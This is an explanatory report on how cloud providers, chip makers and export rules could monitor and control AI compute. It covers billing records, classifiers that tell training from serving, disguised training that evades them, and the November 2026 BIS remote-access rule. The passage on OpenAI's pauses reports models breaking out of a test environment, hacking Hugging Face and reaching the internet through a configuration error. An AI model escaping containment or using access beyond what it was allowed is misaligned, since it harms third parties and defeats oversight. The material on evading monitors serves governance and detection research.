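# Cloud and chip providers as monitors and custodians of AI compute

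## Who holds AI chips and what they could be asked to do

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, which a small number of firms design, sell, house and rent out. Since about 2023, researchers and governments have proposed a public role for these firms, in which they would monitor how customers use the chips, vouch for that use to outsiders, or hold chips on someone else's behalf. How much of this a firm could do depends on its place in the supply chain between the chip's designer and its final user.

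### From designer to user

Nvidia designs its chips but has no factories, so contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make them to order. Server makers then mount the chips on boards and in racks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, notes that Nvidia often reaches its final customers indirectly, through server makers or other distributors. A chip may therefore belong for some weeks to a firm that doesn't intend to use it, and Nvidia may book the sale before the eventual operator has the hardware. No one can switch the chip off at this stage because it isn't running yet, but each firm along the way can refuse to pass it on. Whoever holds the chip can also send it to the wrong place, which is the simplest form of diversion.

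A delivered chip has to be installed before it earns income. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer cloud provider that specialises in renting out AI chips), said in May 2025 that this took about three months, and by the end of that year it said a matter of weeks. Once the chip is running, several parties have some control over it. The operator of the building can cut the power and the network. The cloud provider runs the management software and can close a customer's account. The customer uses the chip over a network and can stop its own jobs, but it cannot prevent the operator or the provider from stopping them. Nvidia no longer owns or possesses the chip. It can still refuse the buyer's next order or withhold support, but it could keep control of a chip it has sold only by building that control into the hardware or the software.

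Some companies design, own and operate their own AI chips. Google designs a processor called the TPU and Amazon designs one called Trainium, and both have mostly kept these chips in their own data centres. But Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, plans to sell TPUs to outside customers.

### Four ways for a developer to get compute

A developer can rent AI chips from a neocloud or from a hyperscaler, one of the largest general cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It can also put its own servers in another firm's building (colocation) or run a data centre itself. The table gives the usual position in each case, though contracts vary.

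| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who has physical possession | Who can cut the developer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler, sometimes in a leased building | The hyperscaler, by closing the account |
| Renting from a neocloud | The neocloud | The neocloud, often in a leased building | The neocloud, by closing the account; its landlord, by cutting the power |
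| Own servers in another firm's building | The developer, or a firm that leases the servers to it | The building's operator | The operator, by cutting power or network |
| Own data centre | The developer | The developer | No outside provider; at most the electricity supplier or the state |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, owns very little of the hardware it uses and relies on several providers. It calls Amazon Web Services its primary cloud provider and training partner. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal figures from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public: $111 billion in contracts with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, plus up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips from two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment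 in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

Anthropic has also begun something close to colocation. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion. One firm may own the chips and a second may control physical access to the building, while Anthropic decides what runs. A regulator that wanted "the provider" to keep records would first have to specify which firm it meant.

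In some rental arrangements, the developer gives up control of the machines altogether. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud and sells access to them, and OpenAI takes a share of the revenue without operating the chips.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though they are more tentative than the institute's usual data. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same peak computing speed. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two.

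Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI, which mainly rents, used around 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15 per cent of what was running. Anthropic, which also mainly rents, probably used a little over a million. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 600,000 to 700,000, most of them in its own data centres. The five best-supplied developers, which are these three and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

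These figures offer some comfort to anyone who wants an outside firm to watch the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so an outside firm is already involved. There are also few large owners to deal with. Five companies (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle) accounted for a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026. But Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners and does not explicitly model chips smuggled into China.

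Ownership of AI chips may be spreading out, since Nvidia said that smaller customers led its growth in that quarter, but use seems to be concentrating. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute between them and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would then use about 80 per cent of it within five years. A monitoring scheme might therefore have to supervise more providers even as fewer customers account for most of the use.

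### Regulator, intermediary and regulated firm

A government can ask developers how they use compute, but Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) doubted in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the answers would always be reliable, since developers have growing reasons to obscure them. They proposed that the regulator make the rules, the compute provider apply them to its customers as an intermediary, and the developer comply as the regulated firm.

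Governments have long used private firms in this way. Airlines must check passengers' identities, keep records on them and refuse boarding in specified cases. Some countries require telephone and internet companies to keep data on their customers' activities. Banks must know who their customers are and act against illicit flows of money. The compute proposals rely most heavily on this banking precedent.

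One advantage of regulating AI through cloud providers is that each serves several AI developers, so the regulator has fewer firms to deal with, and far fewer than a bank regulator has. A provider can also sort customers by how much compute they use and leave the small ones alone. It already has much of the relevant information because it has to bill customers. It can also restrict or end a customer's access at any time, whereas a government can't easily recover a chip once it has been exported.

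Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before training a model with more than a set amount of compute. A cloud provider could ask for proof of that notice before giving a customer access to its chips. It would then log the customer's use and compare the log with what the customer had declared. A developer that claimed to have trained several small models, but had trained one large one, would have to explain the mismatch to the provider and perhaps later to the regulator.

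Heim and colleagues divide such work into four roles:

- The securer protects the customer's models, data and algorithms from theft, with guards and locks as well as firewalls and up-to-date firmware.
- The record keeper stores basic facts about who used how much compute.
- The verifier actively checks whether customers are who they claim to be and whether the job on the machines fits its description.
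- The enforcer limits or ends access for customers who break the rules.

Verification and enforcement are deliberately separate roles. A provider may have to cut off a customer because of intelligence gathered by police, and a breach the provider finds itself may call for an investigation or a fine rather than a cutoff. Reporting to the government is also separate, since in many cases the provider would not share its records until it received a warrant. The four roles are not equally feasible. Providers already keep usage records and close accounts, but they cannot check the details of a customer's code or data without looking at them.

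Providers' commercial incentives are just as uneven across the roles. Customers pay for security but not to be reported by their provider, and a provider that turns customers away loses income. Heim and colleagues offer their scheme as a conceptual model rather than a finished policy, and they base the last three roles largely on legal duty.

Custody is a fifth role, not on their list. They use the word "custodian" for providers protecting customers' data and intellectual property, which is part of the securer's work. Custody of compute means holding chips, or the means of running them, on behalf of another party under agreed conditions. Unlike a securer, which keeps thieves out but lets the owner in, a custodian may have to refuse the owner too if the conditions require it. An enforcer also denies access, but to customers, and usually on machines it owns. A custodian might hold chips for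 a government that wants only approved researchers to use them, or for two states that do not trust each other with the keys.

### When the provider is the developer, or its rival

When a developer owns its chips and runs its own data centre, the three-party structure has no outside provider to act as intermediary. Heim and colleagues argued that the rules must cover in-house compute, so that a company could not escape them by calling its use internal. Such rules would close the gap in coverage. They could oblige Meta's data-centre staff to keep records on Meta's AI laboratory, but the same management would be responsible for both, so an outsider would have little more reason to believe the records than to believe the laboratory. Google is a mixed case because about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which could act as an intermediary for Anthropic but hardly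 for Google's own researchers.

Large developers also spread their work across providers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool across four families of chips. Each provider sees only its own share of a developer's work, so a developer could in principle keep every share below a legal threshold. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report in a standard form so that somebody can add up the shares.

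Some companies rent chips to their rivals. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and with it the Grok models, which compete with Claude. In May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays Bloomberg's explanation that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres. According to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, SpaceX's own prospectus described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data,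 and SpaceX has to balance its customer's needs against the training of its own next model.

The deal has since grown. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* puts its maximum value at $120.5 billion through 2029, with monthly payments of about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything. Either side may cancel with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

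On paper, SpaceX now fits the role of intermediary rather well. It owns the chips, houses them and can withdraw them. It also trains a competing model, which gives it a reason to look more closely at Anthropic's work than any regulator would want. But one unnamed customer, Anthropic according to Bloomberg, brought in 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which gives SpaceX a reason to overlook problems. Forlini reports that Anthropic has also warned that its older suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are both investors and competitors, could learn things about its business that would help their own.

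A provider's position in the supply chain can give it the records and the ability to shut off compute, but the firm may still benefit more from misusing them or not using them at all. Any law, contract or treaty that would make such a firm a monitor or custodian therefore needs a way to make it both able to do the work and willing to do it honestly.

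## What a cloud provider can measure and stop

A cloud provider's billing records show who is paying, which chips they have and how long they have had them. The provider also measures power and network traffic to keep its machines running well. It can do all this without opening a customer's files. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers, and interviewed some of the providers, to find out what they record and how easily a customer could falsify it.

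| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Chip type, number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by running the job differently and probably more slowly |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | Partly, in the same way |
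| Code, data and training settings | Not normally | Not applicable |

The billing record is the most useful of these to a monitor. It reveals little about what the chips did, but a customer can't reduce the usage it records without renting fewer chips.

### From chip-hours to training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. To estimate it, a provider multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each and by the time the customer had them. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days can therefore carry out at most

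10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If utilisation, the share of peak speed the customer gets, is 40 per cent, the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A provider that reads the chips' activity counters can measure utilisation instead of assuming it. The measured total is still a ceiling for any one model, because the customer may have trained several models on the same chips or used them part of the time to serve a model to users. A provider can therefore use chip-hours to rule out a very large training run much more convincingly than to prove one.

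A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format, since chips run faster on numbers with fewer digits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak of Nvidia's older A100 as 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A true ceiling therefore has to assume the fastest format the customer can use. Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a US executive order (since rescinded) required a report. At the peak speed used above, about 38,000 would be enough. A rule would have to state which speed to assume, or two honest providers could reach different answers about the same customer.

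Power draw is a poor substitute for chip-hours. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the voltage, and whoever runs the machine can change all three. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared computation could be hidden on A100s without making the power reading look suspicious, as a share of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The worst case was 116 per cent, because hidden work in a faster format could exceed that capacity. This bound is deliberately cautious and real hardware may not reach it, but one disguised schedule still hid at least 41 per cent. Giving the inspector extra powers, such as re-running the declared work under the observed conditions, lowered the bound to about 6 per cent, but a provider would need the customer's code to re-run the work.

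### One run, three providers

Suppose the developer splits its 90-day run equally among three providers working at the same time. Each rents out about 3,333 H100s, which could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations over the run, or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ at 40 per cent utilisation. If a law required a report at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the whole run would exceed the threshold at that utilisation, while each provider's share would stay well below it.

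The developer could also use the three providers in sequence, training on 10,000 chips at one for 30 days, then saving the partly trained model and moving it to the next. Each provider again sees a third of the total computation, but now sees the full speed of the run. This is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the amount. A limit on the rate could catch sequential training, but it would miss a run split across providers at the same time.

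Training a model at several sites at once used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly over very fast links. Newer methods need far less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, whose developers trained it over the internet and synchronised the sites only every 38 minutes. A provider might notice regular exchanges of data with the same outside addresses, but it would struggle to establish that another part of the training run was at those addresses unless the other provider shared its records. The developer could also make the pattern harder to detect by synchronising less often.

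### Telling training from serving

A provider can't tell from chip-hours alone what the chips were doing. Serving a model, which engineers call inference, means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Training also runs the model, but then calculates how each of its parameters should change and updates them. When thousands of chips train a model together, they usually compute, exchange results and start again in step, about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls with the cycle. They send little data to the outside world during the run. Serving has a less regular rhythm, because requests vary in length and arrive at all hours, and every answer has to be sent out of the data center.

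Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to distinguish AI training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their software sorted 98.2 per cent of half-minute samples correctly into training and everything else, and wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the other work as training. Over five rounds, they then disguised training runs and updated the software to recognise the disguises. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the disguises exploited knowledge of an earlier version of the software and were new to the latest one.

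With a reading every half-minute, or 2,880 a day, an error rate of 3 per cent would produce about 88 false alarms a day on a chip doing legitimate work if the errors were spread evenly across jobs. Some kinds of job are likely to cause many alarms and others none. Either way, a provider would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

An instrument outside the chip avoids the risk that someone has tampered with the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings. They also tested training that was disguised to avoid detection. The version hardest to detect updated only a small part of the model and hid those updates among ordinary inference.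 Their improved detector caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule to look for the brief dip in power during an update. Disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent.

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter on a data centre's electricity supply could detect. In simulations, the method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five-minute readings, with 1 per cent false alarms. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step, which hid the run in up to 73 per cent of the readings. Over a full day the method still caught 87 per cent of these disguised runs, and in a trial with a very small model the disguise required 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. An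 honest customer can also set off the alarm, for instance by using a trained model to process a large batch of documents at a steady pace.

All three results come from much simpler settings than a commercial cluster of tens of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and Kimpson and colleagues had to use simulations because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. Cloud providers own those measurements, so they are best placed to test whether the methods work.

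### Where reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning (RL) is probably the hardest form of training for a provider to recognise. Developers use it after the initial training. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. The attempts are generated text, like answers to users, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that producing them takes most of the time in RL. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at over 70 per cent for tasks with many steps. The cluster described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) has a small group of servers that updates the model and a larger group that only generates text.

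Both kinds of generation often run on the same software, but *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) lists some differences that a provider might use to tell them apart. In RL, the tasks come in batches that the developer controls, and a few slow attempts can delay the next update. The servers also need a new copy of the model after each update, which should show up in network traffic.

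A system built by Gao and colleagues weakens even these signs. Chips serving users had a lot of spare capacity (average use was 18.9 per cent in their measurements), so the system runs RL attempts on those chips between users' requests. Over 95 per cent of a model's parameters stay the same from one update to the next, so the system sends only the changes. A provider that had classed these chips as serving users would miss the RL work they also do.

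Rahman and Tajdari don't list RL among their training runs, nor do Gargiulo and Kulp, and the data-centre meter detects only chips that train in step. We therefore can't assume their accuracy figures apply to RL. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference. A rule could count all compute regardless of purpose, but it would then cover a lot of ordinary inference.

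### A test case: OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice in 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said it had halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that RL training and internal inference with the company's leading models resumed on 1 October.

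Provider records could have confirmed parts of this. A very large run normally needs its own block of chips. If OpenAI had told its provider in advance which block it was using, the provider could have checked that those chips went idle and that heavy use began around 28 August. The September claim is easier to check because it also covered internal inference, so RL could not pass for permitted research use. OpenAI also said that it had cut its research environments off from the internet, and a provider could check its traffic logs to see whether those machines were still sending data outside.

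A provider could not have verified other claims. Power and billing records don't identify models, so a provider could not have told "latest models intended for deployment" from older ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and work on customer products were continuing in mid-August, while the largest runs were on hold. Chips were therefore still generating text for legitimate reasons, and RL attempts could have run among that work. A planned run leaves no record until it starts, and a provider can report only on its own chips.

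The safety work itself would have made a provider's records harder to interpret. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and agents working on long tasks look much like RL in such records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers. A provider could not have concluded from a rise in inference after August that training had secretly resumed.

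Only people with access to OpenAI's systems can judge whether the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes. On the main point, that large-scale RL had stopped, a provider could at most have supported the dates, and only if OpenAI had agreed to this beforehand.

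### Encryption, whole servers and hidden customers

So far the provider could read its machines' sensors and the customer was the developer. Neither always holds.

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network. Confidential computing, which the H100 supports, also protects data while the chip is processing it, in a sealed area that the provider's staff can't read. The provider can still see the billing record, the power draw and the volume of network traffic, so it can do the accounting and some of the classification. Confidential computing hides the code and data, which providers don't normally inspect and may be legally forbidden to open.

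Confidential computing could eventually let outsiders learn more. The chip can issue an attestation, a cryptographic proof of its identity or the state of its software. A customer might use one to prove that it had run a particular safety test without revealing the model. Nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues still listed unsolved technical problems and thought that a determined state could probably get around the hardware methods until research had advanced much further.

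In bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole server, with none of the provider's control software between the customer and the chips. Unlike the cloud customer in Rahman and Tajdari's test, who controlled neither the operating system nor the hardware, a bare-metal customer controls the operating system and could feed the provider false readings. The provider would then have to rely on instruments outside the server, such as power meters and network switches, and on its count of servers and hours rented.

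A reseller leases chips in bulk and rents them out to others. The provider knows the reseller's name and total chip-hours, but can't tell from these whether the chips are used by a hundred small firms or one large developer. It can require the reseller to keep its own records, but then has to trust that they are accurate.

Shell companies, which exist mainly to hide who is behind them, are the biggest problem for compute accounting. If the developer in the earlier example had rented from its three providers through three shells, adding up each customer's shares would not have exposed it, because each share would have been under a different name. Banks deal with this by looking for the beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately owns or controls the customer. Heim and colleagues suggest the same check for customers big enough to train leading models, with commissioned intelligence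 reports where necessary. There are few such customers, so the expense seems bearable, but the check would miss a large customer that used many small accounts. To find these accounts, providers could look for ones that share payment details or exchange a lot of data.

### Quotas, suspension and shut-off

Before a run begins, a provider can set a quota, which caps the number of chips a customer may rent, or hold back a request for more until the customer explains it. During the run, it can take away some of the chips, stop the job, or suspend or permanently close the account. These measures apply to accounts and jobs. Heim and colleagues found that providers could not yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, so an order to stop one model might also shut down everything else on the account.

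Mistakes would be common if shut-offs depended on a classifier alone. Suppose a provider has 200 large customers, two of whom are secretly training a model, and judges each customer once with the accuracy that Rahman and Tajdari reported for their software overall. It would almost certainly flag both offenders, but also about six innocent customers, so about three out of four shut-offs would be wrong. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator, and a shut-off does more harm than a report.

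The harm from wrongly stopping a customer's work depends on what the customer was running. A developer can usually resume an interrupted training run from its last saved copy, so it loses time and the rent on idle chips. For 10,000 H100s, that is 240,000 chip-hours a day, or $480,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Wrongly stopping a service is worse, because its users lose access immediately and may not come back.

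Under an internal OpenAI rule that Help Net Security described in August, staff had 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was false, and were otherwise expected to pause the activity. They can decide that quickly because they can examine what the model did, and because OpenAI both makes the decision and bears the loss from a mistaken pause. A provider with only power and traffic records could seldom determine within half an hour whether an alert was false. It would do better to freeze the customer's quota and ask for an explanation, and to shut the customer off only when it has other evidence, such as a police inquiry or a false declaration by the customer.

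## Legal mandates to check customers and report their use

Cloud providers seldom have a commercial reason to ask large customers who owns them or what they are training. Since 2023, researchers and lawmakers in the United States have tried to make asking a legal duty, and the first such duty with worldwide reach took effect on 19 November 2026. It is part of export law rather than AI safety law, so it depends mainly on where a customer's parent company is based and much less on how the customer uses the chips.

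### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's 2023 paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the identity and ownership checks familiar from banking. Providers would keep records on customers above a compute threshold and report the high-risk ones, and the government would adjust the threshold as leading models grew. Egan and Heim also pointed to a gap in US export controls, which restricted who could buy advanced chips but not who could rent them. They argued that controls on rental could be more precise because a provider can adjust a customer's access after the deal is done.

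In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump took office a year later. On his first day, he revoked the executive order that was the basis for the training reports.

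California's legislature went further in August 2024 by passing SB 1047, which covered both foreign and domestic customers. It would have applied to anyone operating a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. When a customer wanted enough compute to train one of the very large models the bill regulated, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, source of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down everything the customer was running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53, the narrower law he signed in 2025, places duties on developers but omits SB 1047's requirements for cluster operators.

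Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, approached the same problem through chip sales. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, but BIS announced in May that it would not enforce it. At the same time, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned exporters that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag, meaning a sign of possible military or weapons use. In January 2026, BIS set conditions in the Federal Register for selling certain chips to China. One was that the Chinese buyer screen its own remote users "to prevent unauthorized remote access".

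Congress has considered a more direct approach. The Remote Access Security Act would expand the definition of an export to include remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. The House of Representatives passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that a revised version had passed the House by May 2026. It had still not become law when BIS acted in November.

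### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule

By 2025, Chinese firms were renting chips abroad that they could not legally buy. Tan cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and the internet company Tencent, which made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third, equivalent to some 1.2 million H100s, of the compute that China could use to train its most advanced models. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

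BIS released its rule on 16 November as an interim final rule, meaning it took effect while the public could still comment. The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre gives or will give covered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. "Covered companies" here means those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the duty by declining to confirm what it strongly suspects.

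The duty continues after the sale and, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. For example, a Thai operator might buy 5,000 H100s for local banks and two years later rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips haven't moved, and the operator would need a licence. US companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt. BIS reviews applications case by case but, according to ChinaTalk, has not said what factors it will weigh.

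An operator that already served covered companies above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence if it wants to continue. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the penalty for missing the deadline is future export restrictions, so the operator might keep its existing chips but be unable to buy more. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which prohibition such a licence would exempt the operator from.

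### The threshold in chips

BIS set the threshold at 12 million in aggregate total processing performance. Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip performance in US export rules. It equals the number of operations that a chip can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

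989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same. BIS therefore doesn't have to determine which number format the customer is using. Having to do so is a difficulty with thresholds based on training compute.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the limit at 758 H100s, since each has a TPP of 15,832 and the threshold is 12 million. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them reach the threshold. Only computing power that covered companies can use counts, so a site with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 to a Chinese firm without a licence. It apparently could not rent 400 to each of two Chinese firms, because WilmerHale describes the total as the access that covered companies receive together.

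The next table applies the threshold to the two rentals, assuming INF Tech's Blackwell chips were B200s. The last column shows how much training each customer could do in 90 days with 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold (758 H100s or 334 B200s) | 12 million | 1 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
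| INF Tech, 2,300 chips | 82.8 million | 6.9 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent, 15,000 chips | 540 million | 45 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

Both rentals are far above the threshold, and neither could continue past the deadline without a licence. Tencent's is much larger and could reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting level in the revoked US order, in about three months. Tan considers INF Tech's chips enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. A customer renting exactly the threshold amount would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

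BIS therefore set the threshold well below what a leading developer needs. SB 1047's cluster duties would have applied only from about 130 times that computing speed. Even the AI Diffusion Rule let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. According to ChinaTalk, an advantage of the low threshold is that it also covers large installations that only serve finished models to users. But it also requires BIS and the providers to examine many customers who could not train a leading model.

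### Linked sites, indirect customers and recommender systems

BIS adds up the computing power at linked data centres so that a customer cannot stay below the threshold simply by spreading its chips over several buildings. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole", even if the sites are not physically connected.

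This clearly covers one operator with several sites. It is less clear whether it covers a Chinese developer that rents 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated providers and synchronises them over the internet. The developer would have 14,000 chips while every provider stayed below the threshold. BIS might argue that the shared training run links the sites, but a provider that didn't know about the other 19 could hardly know that it was over the limit. The summaries of the rule don't describe a central register where anyone could add up the shares.

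A developer could also put another company between itself and the data centre. Section 744.24 covers indirect access, including access through an intermediary. Greenberg Traurig explains that it also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains, helps to train or supplies models for a covered company. For example, a software firm in Singapore with Singaporean owners might rent 1,000 H100s to build a model for a company in Shanghai. The firm would pass an ownership check, and its billing records would look like any other customer's. The data centre would have to ask the firm about its clients, and would often have only the firm's answer to rely on.

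BIS requires no licence in one case, when a covered company uses the compute only for a commercial recommender system. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products or content, such as the videos in a social media feed. It does not qualify if it also generates text, images or software. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

The exclusion could matter a great deal for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Recommending videos uses a great deal of computing power, so ByteDance might well be truthful if it claimed the exclusion. But the same chips can train a language model, and a provider that doesn't look at code or data would struggle to show that they had never been used to do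 so. Tests that distinguish training from serving would not settle the matter, because developers train recommender systems too. It is up to BIS to interpret the exclusion and check claims to it, and Chris McGuire, quoted in ChinaTalk, warned that a broad reading would make it an enormous loophole.

### Sellers check data centres, and data centres check customers

BIS cannot easily inspect a data centre in Johor, but it has a strong hold on the companies that sell chips and servers to that data centre. The rule uses this hold in several steps:

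1. Before the sale, the seller obtains information about the data centre's own KYC checks. These have to establish whether covered persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers.
2. The seller keeps this information so that it can give it to BIS.
3. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, the seller must treat this as a red flag. Unless it resolves the doubt, BIS presumes that it knew of a prohibited use.
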